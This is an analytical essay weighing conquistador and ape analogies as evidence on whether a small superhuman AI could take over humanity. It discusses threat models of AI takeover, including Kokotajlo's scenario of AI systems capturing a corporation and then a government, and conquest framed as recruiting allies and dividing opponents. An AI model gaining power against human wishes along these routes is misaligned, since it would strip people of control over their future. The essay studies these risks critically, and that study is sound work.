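# Conquistadors, chimpanzees and other historical analogies for AI overpowering humanity

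## The question, and what an analogy can prove

Historical analogies for AI takeover compare a possible conflict between humanity and advanced AI with cases in which a small or physically weak party overpowered a much larger or stronger one. Writers on AI risk rely mainly on two comparisons. In the early 1500s, Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of about a thousand men or fewer brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and seized major ports around the Indian Ocean. Humans also now largely determine whether gorillas and chimpanzees survive, though both animals are physically stronger than we are.

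Both comparisons bear on whether an AI that starts with few resources, but is more capable than any human, could defeat billions of people. Whether it would try is a separate question. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the usual argument that AI threatens human survival into three steps. The steps are that superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, that those goals would probably be bad for humans, and that systems with bad goals could take control of the future. The analogies mostly concern the last step.

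"Superhuman AI" means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. Some writers use a lower threshold. For example, Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the prospects of advanced AI, uses "superhuman" for systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The difference matters because a slight advantage over the best human strategist is a much weaker reason to expect an AI to win than a vast one.

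"Takeover" means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A cyberattack that did enormous damage but from which people recovered would not count. A takeover need not involve a war, a single AI or a sudden event. Grace allows for both rapid destruction and a slow process in which AI systems accumulate power and resources until humans are no longer in control.

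### The combined-strength model

One common answer, which may be called the combined-strength model, is that an AI could win only if it were stronger than everyone else put together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, kept hearing this view in conversation and wrote about the conquistadors to dispute it. He named Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as two people he had heard it from, though the summary is in his words.

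The model requires a lot of growth from an AI that starts small. Nobody can really add up money, soldiers, weapons and knowledge into one quantity called power, but if someone could, an AI in a laboratory might command a millionth of the world's total. To match everyone else combined, it would have to double its power about twenty times while the rest of the world stood still, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by a little over a million. If the rest of the world grows too, the AI needs about twenty more doublings than the rest. A state that already holds a tenth of the world's power needs only a little over three.

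An AI could meet the requirement in one of three ways. It could start with great power, for instance as the instrument of a country like China or the United States. It could grow much faster than everyone else for a while, which would probably take an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version makes further improvements. This would have to happen in one place, because if many laboratories went through it together, no one's share of the total would change much. Or the AI could have technology so advanced that each unit of its resources counted for a million of anyone else's. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo said that people reach this last option by picturing an AI that appears in some lab with very little money and concluding that only godlike intelligence or technology could make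 it a match for the world.

There are decent reasons to doubt that an AI would meet the requirement. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased them before arguing the other side. Sudden jumps in technology are very rare. One project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and trade and theft spread what it does produce. If a front-runner pulls ahead anyway, the others can form a coalition against it. People who make these arguments often cite Christiano, whose own position is more specific. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's later correction of his 2019 essay, quotes Christiano granting that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. As Kokotajlo understands him, Christiano does not extend this to smaller bodies such as companies. The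 combined-strength model would predict this difference, since a major power begins with a large share.

The model also has a popular short form, which Kokotajlo calls the China Argument in a later review of the AI Impacts post that began the discussion. The argument is that China is far more capable than the most capable human being and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human to do it. To show why the question matters, Kokotajlo cites a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of a complete takeover at only 40 percent even assuming that an AI had already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

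The model's weak point is the word "combined", because adding up the strength of every other actor assumes they would all fight together. Kokotajlo replies to Christiano that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines AI systems capturing a corporation, which then captures the US government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than through war. Each time an actor wins over an ally or takes control of an institution, strength moves from the opposing side to its own, without any growth in the total or a wonder weapon.

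A defender of the model can answer that an actor with enough allies is by then stronger than everyone who remains, so the model still holds. That is fair, but the model then loses most of its interest, because people used it to infer how strong an AI must be at the outset. It can't settle that if an actor can gain the strength it needs from others along the way. The question becomes how easily a small party can recruit, divide or deceive a large one, and we might learn something about this from past cases.

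### Two kinds of case

In one family of analogies, one human group overpowers another. Kokotajlo's examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Both sides were human, so there was no large gap in natural intelligence between them. The cases are evidence about whether a small group can defeat a large one when its advantages are moderate.

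The other family of analogies concerns one species dominating another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both compare humans beside more intelligent machines to apes beside humans, and Grace remarks that introductions to AI risk often open with this kind of comparison. The gap in mental ability between apes and humans is wide, but early humans never planned to subjugate gorillas, and the process took far longer than any war. The comparison therefore bears on whether greater intelligence tends to bring dominance in the long run, and much less on how a particular campaign would go.

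### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy reasons from a known case, the source case, to an unknown one, the target case. Here the source case might be the fall of the Aztec empire, and the target case is a conflict between superhuman AI and humanity. Adapted from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the argument runs:

1. The source case had outcome C.
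2. The target case resembles the source case in the relevant ways.
3. Therefore the target case will have outcome C.

The argument's premises can be true and its conclusion false, so it can support the conclusion but not prove it. How strongly it supports the conclusion depends almost entirely on what "relevant" means.

For an analogy to support a prediction, the resemblance has to include whatever caused the outcome. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. Since Earth has life, he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that the other planets do too. Jupiter has every feature on Reid's list, but it has no solid ground or seas. The list leaves out what allowed life to arise on Earth, such as liquid water at the surface, and adding more similarities of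 the same kind would not have helped.

The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a formal condition in 1966. She required that the features the two cases share be causally connected to the outcome in the source case, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the condition as sound in spirit but too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly guessed, without a causal theory, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. But he then called for the experiment. Nobody can test an AI takeover by experiment, so an analogy for AI has to rely much more on causes than Franklin's did.

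The condition makes some similarities between AI and the conquistadors irrelevant. Cortés was vastly outnumbered by his opponents, as an AI in a laboratory would be, but that is not why he won Mexico. The analogy is only as good as the case that an AI would have whatever did let him win, or a substitute for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has produced an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy, or even a plausible candidate. Counting similarities and subtracting differences fails because many of both have no bearing on the conclusion. Each analogy therefore has to be checked individually, using facts about conquest, apes and AI.

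### What people use analogies for

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a critic of how writers on AI risk use analogies, distinguished three uses for them. Two of them give no evidence that AI could take over. One is to explain an unfamiliar idea. Someone who has never considered living at the mercy of a more capable being can grasp the idea quickly from the gorilla's situation. The other is to evoke a picture, such as a handful of armoured strangers at the gates of a great city, that leaves the listener with a feeling about how things will go. An idea can be explained well and still be false, and making a picture of defeat vivid doesn't make the defeat more likely. *A causal approach to analogy*, by the philosopher Pietsch, draws a related distinction between conceptual and predictive analogical reasoning, and only a predictive analogy bears on who would win.

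The remaining use of analogies that Barnett describes is statistical. A case can serve as one member of a reference class, the full set of comparable cases, including failures. From that set one could estimate how often an outcome occurs, which is its base rate. If forty small expeditions had attacked large states and four had won, the base rate of success would be one in ten. Someone who knew only about the four victories could not have worked this out, and might have guessed a far higher figure. Barnett considers such analogies weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, and he complains that people pick the ones that suit them.

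In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this before, which he thought was largely because such an AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Deciding which class an AI belongs to is a deeper problem than the missing data. It might belong with small invading forces, new species or new technologies, and the base rate could differ enormously between them.

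A fourth use of an analogy is as a counterexample, which is mostly how Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors. One true case is enough to refute the claim that a small force never conquers a much stronger opponent without an overwhelming technological advantage. The case does not have to be typical, and it does not matter who chose it, although selective choice would ruin an estimate of how often such conquests happen.

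That immunity comes with a very modest conclusion, because showing that something can happen leaves open the possibility that it hardly ever does. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, concludes that conquest by a small force is "occasionally possible" and that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. He adds that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. The combined-strength model also concerns control of the whole world, which no one has ever achieved. The conquests can refute only a general principle about how conquest works, from which people had derived the claim about the world. Someone could give up the principle and still think the world is a special case, for example because an AI would face states that know far more about one another than the Aztecs knew about Spain.

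### Three tests

Whether a case serves as a counterexample or as one entry in a reference class, three questions decide what it is worth.

1. *Is the description of the source case correct?* "A few hundred Spaniards conquered an empire of millions" is a different claim from "a few hundred Spaniards joined a large local army that conquered an empire of millions". Only historians' evidence can tell us which is closer to the truth, and for the apes the evidence has to come from biology.

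2. *What caused the outcome?* A correct description usually leaves several candidates standing, such as better weapons, disease, luck or divisions among the losers. Comparison helps here. If a candidate was absent from a similar case that ended the same way, it was probably not necessary, though it may still have mattered where it was present.

3. *Would that cause be present with AI?* The match need not be literal. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors owed much to their experience of earlier conquests, and he concedes that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over a world. He suggests that an advantage in intelligence might bring the same benefits. That is a claim about AI, and it needs evidence about AI.

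An analogy that fails one of these tests does not support the case for takeover, but its failure is not evidence that humanity would win. Similarly, Reid's list was an equally poor reason to believe in life on Mars or to rule it out.

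## The conquistador argument and why the conquests succeeded

Kokotajlo takes his three counterexamples from one part of Europe and one generation. He based the February 2020 post on encyclopedia articles and warned readers that he was not a historian, so his historical accounts need checking before the lessons he draws from them.

### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in the spring of 1519. Kokotajlo puts his force at about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an Aztec empire of several million people. Lakeman (2025) gives similar figures, about 400 soldiers and 6 million inhabitants, in *Conquest of the Incas*, an essay that relies on a conquistador's memoir and a popular history.

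On his way inland, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others, most importantly the Tlaxcalans, whose state had held out against the Aztecs for decades. He entered Tenochtitlan, an island capital of perhaps 200,000 people, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him. The governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the city revolted, Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night, losing about half their army. They recovered in Tlaxcala, returned in May 1521 with a huge allied force and took the city that August.

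Kokotajlo gets two things wrong here. He places the alliance with Tlaxcala after the escape, but it began in September 1519, before Cortés had seen the capital. He also repeats the story that Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. According to the historian John Schwaller in the University of Kansas' *‘Conquest of Mexico’ chronicles complex history of Spanish contact with New World*, tropical waters had nearly ruined the hulls, so the men grounded the ships, saved the sails, rope and metal, and burned the timber. The mistake about Tlaxcala matters more, because it hides how early Cortés came to depend on local help.

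Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them with horses, four cannons and fewer than a dozen harquebuses, which were slow and inaccurate early guns. The empire had perhaps 10 million inhabitants. Its ruler, Atahualpa, was just winning a four-year civil war against his half-brother and had camped outside the town of Cajamarca with 30,000 to 80,000 men. Pizarro invited him into the town square, hid his own men in the surrounding buildings and captured him. He collected an enormous ransom, had Atahualpa strangled in July 1533, and then occupied the capital, Cusco, with another of Atahualpa's half-brothers, Manco Inca, as a puppet emperor.

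By Lakeman's account, the 168 Spaniards at Cajamarca faced only the 5,000 or 6,000 Incas who entered the square, not the 80,000 they are often said to have defeated. He writes that the army outside then obeyed its captive emperor's order not to attempt a rescue. His figures are doubtful, though, since he reports more dead (6,000 to 7,000) than men entering the square.

In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, although Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

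Albuquerque's case differs from the other two in ways that Kokotajlo mostly acknowledges. Albuquerque had more support from home, his enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did, and he wanted ports rather than empires. But Kokotajlo wrongly writes at one point that three conquerors took three empires. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese kept to the sea and the coast, and deferred to the great Asian powers on land. Albuquerque's conquests are good evidence that a small force can take and hold valuable places against much larger opponents, but no evidence that it can bring down an empire.

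### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo stresses that the conquerors won quickly despite:

1. having a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power;
2. having technology and cunning that were better than their opponents', but not that much better;
3. knowing very little about the world when the conquest began;
4. being disunited.

The conquistadors had poor information and were divided among themselves. Cortés set out with little more than rumours of a rich empire, and he was defying his superiors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war against those of his former partner, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

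The second matters most for the argument, and it depends on what caused the victories. Kokotajlo attributes them partly to technology. To show that technology wasn't the only cause, he imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks the Spaniards also had strategic and diplomatic skill. They knew whom to ally with, when they could get away with breaking their word, and how to talk their way out of a hopeless position. One small region is unlikely to have produced so many born geniuses at once, so he attributes the skill to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

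Lakeman's essay supports the part about Pizarro. By 1532 Pizarro, a distant cousin of Cortés, had spent decades on expeditions in the Americas, and he planned to copy the Mexican campaign, including the capture of the emperor. But the evidence for superior cunning is more mixed than Kokotajlo suggests. Atahualpa let the Spaniards approach because he meant to capture them, much as they meant to capture him. Most of Pizarro's men were sailors, blacksmiths and merchants with little or no military experience, who had bought their weapons on credit.

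Lakeman also thinks the military gap was very large. In his telling, Inca armies had no effective defence against armoured horsemen on flat ground, and native weapons rarely killed a man in iron armour. Forty riders routed an army of at least 10,000 near Cusco. If he is right, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a force with a modest advantage can do. Kokotajlo replied to a similar point in his June 2020 talk, saying that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that their expedition came close to annihilation several times.

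The stories of Spanish invincibility also come largely from the men who benefited from telling them. In *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller 2025), Vitus Huber warns that historians have found hidden agendas both in Cortés's letters to the king and in the memoir by Bernal Díaz that Lakeman uses. Inca commanders also adapted by learning to fight cavalry on slopes, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. The Spanish advantage in open battle was real and probably larger than Kokotajlo allows, but it depended on the terrain and shrank as the Incas learned.

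The old explanation that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods can be dropped. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) opens with Francisco López de Gómara, who was among the first to make this claim in print. He was Cortés's chaplain and secretary, and when he published it in 1552 he had never been to the Americas. Kokotajlo also rejects the story.

By the time of the talk, Kokotajlo had a more general model, in which military takeover is a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror wins obedience partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better "Schelling point", an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Each victory brings new allies, who fight in the next battle, so the conqueror never has to face everyone at once.

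Under this model, a force of 500 that doubles with each success passes 100,000 after eight successes. In the discussion after the talk, one participant compared the process to an epidemic. Once a conqueror's advantage is large enough for each victory to make the next one easier, how far the conquest goes may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Another participant asked why, then, nobody has conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that empires get harder to run as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive and the members have less reason to stick together as their enemies become weaker and more distant. That seems right, but it means early success is a poor guide to how far a conquest will go.

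### Who conquered Mexico?

Cortés landed with 500 men in an empire of five million, a ratio of 1 to 10,000. That ratio compares soldiers with a whole population, but counting only troops, Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force at about a thousandth the size of Tenochtitlan's.

In his figures for the final siege, however, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and faced 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. At the extremes of these ranges, the attackers were either outnumbered nearly four to one or outnumbered the defenders two and a half to one. In the middle of the ranges, the two sides were broadly similar in size. Spaniards made up about one percent of the army that took the city.

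Many historians would say that this leaves no puzzle to explain. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories, Dyck (2024) argues that it is misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztecs a falsehood because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did most to popularise this view, now regrets even the phrase "native allies", since local leaders often initiated the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians Dyck reviews, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war in which the Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards for their own ends.

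These historians' description is correct, and it rules out the popular version of the argument, in which a tiny force defeats millions by itself. It weakens Kokotajlo's version much less, because he gave the number of allies in his original post and his model predicts that a successful conqueror will end up with a coalition like this one. Cortés got most of his strength by recruiting allies, a route that the combined-strength model leaves out.

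Still, the Spaniards' local allies may have been so numerous that the Spaniards hardly mattered. If the Tlaxcalans would have won anyway, the conquest is an example of a large local army defeating its neighbour with a little foreign help. The best evidence against this is that the Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades without winning, and Tenochtitlan fell within two years of their alliance with Cortés. The anthropologist Ross Hassig suggests that so few Spaniards could have made a difference because their horses and guns could break an enemy line, which native armies found hard to do, and thousands of allied warriors could then exploit the gap.

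The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that no local ruler managed the reverse, by playing the quarrelling Spaniards off against one another and taking over at the end. He attributes this partly to cunning but mostly to "other things", which he does not identify. This omission is a serious gap in the argument, because an AI that recruited human allies would also have to end up ruling them. One possible explanation is that the Spaniards could bring more men from overseas, while nobody in Mexico could threaten Spain.

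How much credit each side deserves will probably stay uncertain, since nearly everyone who wrote about the war wanted something from the Spanish crown. Cortés wanted pardon and reward, and the Tlaxcalans wanted privileges. Some later Tlaxcalan documents describe a local nobleman, Don Zacarías de Santiago, greeting Cortés in 1519, though he belonged to a delegation that visited the king in 1584. Huber and Schwaller's volume discusses his case, and Huber points out that every surviving indigenous text about the conquest was written after the war, most of them decades after.

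### The dispute over disease

The most important objection to Kokotajlo's explanation came from Matthew Barnett, who argued in an exchange soon after the post appeared that epidemics had destroyed the American societies and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or other Old World diseases, which on some estimates eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of them. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro encountered.

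Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people did have immunity to these diseases and Europeans failed to conquer most states until the late nineteenth century. He thought that if disease was the real cause, the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics and has little to do with small advantages in strategy.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic. In Mexico, he argued, Cortés had already allied with the Tlaxcalans and seized the emperor before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed people on both sides because both armies were mostly Native American. He added that if tropical diseases kept Europeans out of Africa, then Africa is not an example of their technology and skill failing.

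His main reply was that even if disease removed 90 percent of an empire's strength, a force facing odds of 1 to 10,000 would then face odds of 1 to 1,000. Its victory would still need explaining.

Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people stops functioning, because its chain of command collapses, many of the survivors are blind or nursing relatives, and nobody brings in the harvest. Another participant restated the disagreement in numbers, and Barnett and Kokotajlo both largely accepted the summary. Kokotajlo assumed that losing 90 percent of its population reduces a society's power by about 90 percent, while Barnett assumed a reduction of something like 99.9 percent. On Barnett's figure, the odds against the conquistadors fall from 10,000:1 to 10:1, and it isn't very unusual for a well-armed force to win at 10:1.

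But neither side should use the 90 percent figure, because it describes the toll of repeated epidemics over generations. For the period of the wars, Barnett himself quoted 40 percent for the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo recalled about half. Those losses are comparable to Europe's in the Black Death. Kokotajlo predicted, without having checked, that no small band of outsiders had taken over a European kingdom after the plague. Estimates for Peru differ widely. Barnett's source has 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population dying within a few years, while Lakeman gives about 200,000 deaths from the first epidemic, or some 2 percent of the population.

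The deaths of particular people may have mattered more than the total number of deaths. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power, as it had killed Huayna Capac and his heir. The epidemic in Mexico came too late to explain how Cortés built his alliance, but it probably weakened the city's defence. In Peru, disease arrived before the Spanish and did more to shape events. But Inca heirs normally fought one another for the throne, so a civil war could easily have happened without an epidemic. Lakeman adds that smallpox and the civil war had killed many of the people Pizarro had hoped to recruit.

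Albuquerque's example is less conclusive than Kokotajlo hoped. Albuquerque took ports, as Barnett pointed out, so his success cannot show that the Spaniards would have brought down two empires without disease. Disease may also help explain why the Spaniards ended up dominant. Barnett noted that Cortés's native allies did not survive in great numbers either, and that only the Spanish prospered afterwards.

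In response to Barnett and others, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the post. He withdrew it after reading what he described as three giant history books, and said that his original claims had been correct. In a later review of the post, he wrote that the disease objection seemed to have been "pretty wrong".

Kokotajlo has a good case that disease was not the main cause in Mexico. But dropping the caveat about chaos goes too far, because both Spanish victories depended on deep divisions among the people they attacked. The Aztecs had resentful subjects and a hostile neighbour. The Incas had conquered most of their territory within about sixty years, and roughly 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled the whole empire. A better caveat would mention divided opponents instead. Kokotajlo could accept that without changing his argument much, since he argued in the exchange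 that civil wars and rebellions are common enough without any plague.

### How long control took

Kokotajlo's claim is about quick conquest, but the Spaniards were quick only in removing the rulers. Cortés took Tenochtitlan a little over two years after landing, but Huber notes that in 1525 the Spaniards and their allies were still far from full control of central Mexico. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya fought beside the Spaniards and then rose against them twice.

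The conquest of Peru took longer. Manco Inca escaped in 1536, destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cusco, but failed to retake it. In *The Last Days of the Incas*, Wiener introduces an interview with the historian Kim MacQuarrie by describing a 36-year guerrilla war. The last independent Inca state fell in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

Even then, the Spaniards governed largely through local nobles and existing systems of tribute and labour because, as Schwaller says in the University of Kansas article, there were never enough of them to do otherwise. Restall lists the belief that the conquest was soon complete as one of his seven myths.

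Kokotajlo replies that we should measure how long the people under attack have before it becomes unrealistic to drive the invaders out, rather than how long the invaders take to gain full control. That is the time that matters to the people under attack, even if the worst consequences arrive much later. The distinction is a good one, and it fits the definition of takeover as lasting control, since Spanish rule in Mexico survived for about 300 years despite its gaps. However, the point when expelling the invaders becomes unrealistic is hard to date. Peru had probably not reached it by 1536, when Manco's forces had Cusco surrounded, so the Incas might still have won at least three and a half years after the Spanish captured their emperor.

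## The comparison with gorillas and chimpanzees

The conquests can't supply evidence about large differences in intelligence, so writers on AI risk turn to apes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) notes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, while humans have cleverer brains. He thinks we owe our dominant position to those brains. He argues that if machines one day surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them, as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves.

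In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. He calls this the gorilla problem, and writes that gorillas have essentially no future beyond the one we allow them. He doesn't think humanity's position is hopeless, and much of the book proposes a different way of building AI, whereas gorillas had no control over how humans developed.

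The argument behind both statements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Superhuman AI would exceed humans in a similar way.
4. Therefore humanity's fate would depend on superhuman AI.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since humans decide how much forest gorillas keep and whether hunters may shoot them. But a species that depends on humans need not be destroyed by them. The number of mountain gorillas had fallen to several hundred by the 1980s and is now more than a thousand, largely because people chose to protect them. The conclusion is therefore compatible with an AI that looks after us well. Such an outcome would still be a takeover if people did not want it and could not undo it.

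### Intelligence or culture?

Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who died because they did not know how to find and prepare food in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well. He also describes isolated populations that lost difficult crafts, such as boat building, after becoming too small to maintain them. Henrich credits human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. He argues that an individual human without that inheritance is not much more intelligent than an ape.

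In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding applies this view to the argument about machines. He accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but he thinks the most important differences are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their groups. On his account, human power grew out of the exchange of information between brains over thousands of years, and a single brain achieves little alone.

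The timing of humanity's rise suggests that better brains were not its only cause. David Chapman, another critic, writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees", in a passage that a reader quotes under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Bostrom himself estimates that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Human brains hardly changed between 5000 BC and today, so better brains can't explain the later acceleration.

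Chapman overstates his case, though. Long before farming, humans had spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Many of the largest animals died out after humans arrived. Hunter-gatherers also depended on fire, cooking and other techniques they had to learn from one another, so their cultural advantage over other apes is much older than writing or cities.

### Apes and children compared

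If humans dominate because each of us is better at thinking in general, we might expect even small children to outdo apes at every kind of task. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested how well the participants understood space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested how well they could learn from others and understand what others were trying to communicate or do. In one social task, an experimenter showed them how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, but the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

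Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, getting about 68 percent right. On the social tasks the children scored about 74 percent and the apes about 33 percent. Herrmann's team took this as evidence that humans have a special talent for learning from others, rather than being more intelligent generally.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the tests as the apes, and so did the birds in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally clever, or the tests are too coarse to show their differences. The children were also only two years old, and adult humans reason about the physical world far better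 than any ape.

The gap in social skills is harder to dismiss, but it may not be wholly innate. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis that it comes partly from differences in infancy. Young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore alone, whereas human babies stay where they are put for months and learn by watching their caregivers.

Chimpanzees may even beat humans at some mental tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who saw numerals flash on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then touched their positions in order. With five numerals he was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for university students. Vinding cites chimpanzees' superior working memory as a fact, but this result doesn't establish it, because Ayumu had practised far more than the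 students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people who practised enough could match him.

Firmer evidence that apes can reason comes from an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda, described in F. D. Flam's column for ThePrint, *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ*. Chimpanzees chose between two containers that might hold food, and they changed their minds when better evidence appeared. When the researchers revealed that one clue was only a picture of fruit, the chimpanzees discounted it and went back to weaker clues they had seen earlier.

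Some critics, including the writer Kevin Kelly, go further and deny that "more intelligent" means anything, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. Russell answers Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* with the example of the chimpanzee's supposed advantage in memory. If one such advantage made comparison meaningless, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees either, yet humans still dominate them. Russell's reply works even if the memory result is wrong, because one species can dominate another without being ahead in every ability, provided it is ahead in the abilities that matter.

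### Culture needs brains

The usual reply to Henrich's readers is that the capacity for culture comes from human brains. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes since the 1930s, and none came close to learning what a human child learns there. Culture explains why a modern engineer can do more than a hunter-gatherer with a similar brain, but it can't explain why chimpanzees learn so much less than children raised in the same home.

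Comparisons among other primates also link social skill to brain size. *Reading wild minds* tested several primate species in simple competitive games against human opponents. Species with larger brains were better at working out what an opponent was thinking, but group size made no difference. Learning from others may also make a species better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones, though both lived in zoos under similar conditions. The study compared only two species, so something other than sociability could explain the difference. But Henrich himself describes a feedback loop in which useful knowledge favored bigger brains, and bigger brains then produced more knowledge.

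Bostrom's view is closer to this than his critics tend to suggest. He calls the human advantage in general intelligence modest, and says that it compounded as each generation built on the last. He writes in his first chapter that fairly minor changes in the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture far better than any other species. The second premise can still be defended if it is restated as roughly the claim that humans control the fate of other apes because human brains can build up knowledge together. But this version makes the third premise harder to defend. Chimpanzees live at the mercy of a whole civilisation, so it is no longer enough that an AI would be cleverer than any individual human.

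### Can the same step happen twice?

Vinding argues that AI could not exceed humans in the way that humans exceed chimpanzees, because the human advantage came from two steps that can only be taken once. Humans acquired a symbolic language that can express complex ideas, and they developed cumulative technology, which keeps improving. He calls each a "zero-to-one" difference. Chimpanzees have no physics, for example, while humans can predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A superhuman AI could make those predictions a little better, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

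He also rejects the idea that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. We know the laws of physics and a good deal of economics and game theory, all of which would apply to an AI too. That seems right, but understanding an opponent in general terms doesn't mean we could beat it. A chess player can know all the rules, understand why a move was strong once someone explains it, and still lose.

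"Zero-to-one" slightly overstates the difference between chimpanzees and humans, because chimpanzees can learn skills from one another that they fail to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees for three months, and none had worked out how to open it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to open the box from them. But chimpanzees don't seem to build one improvement on another, as humans do.

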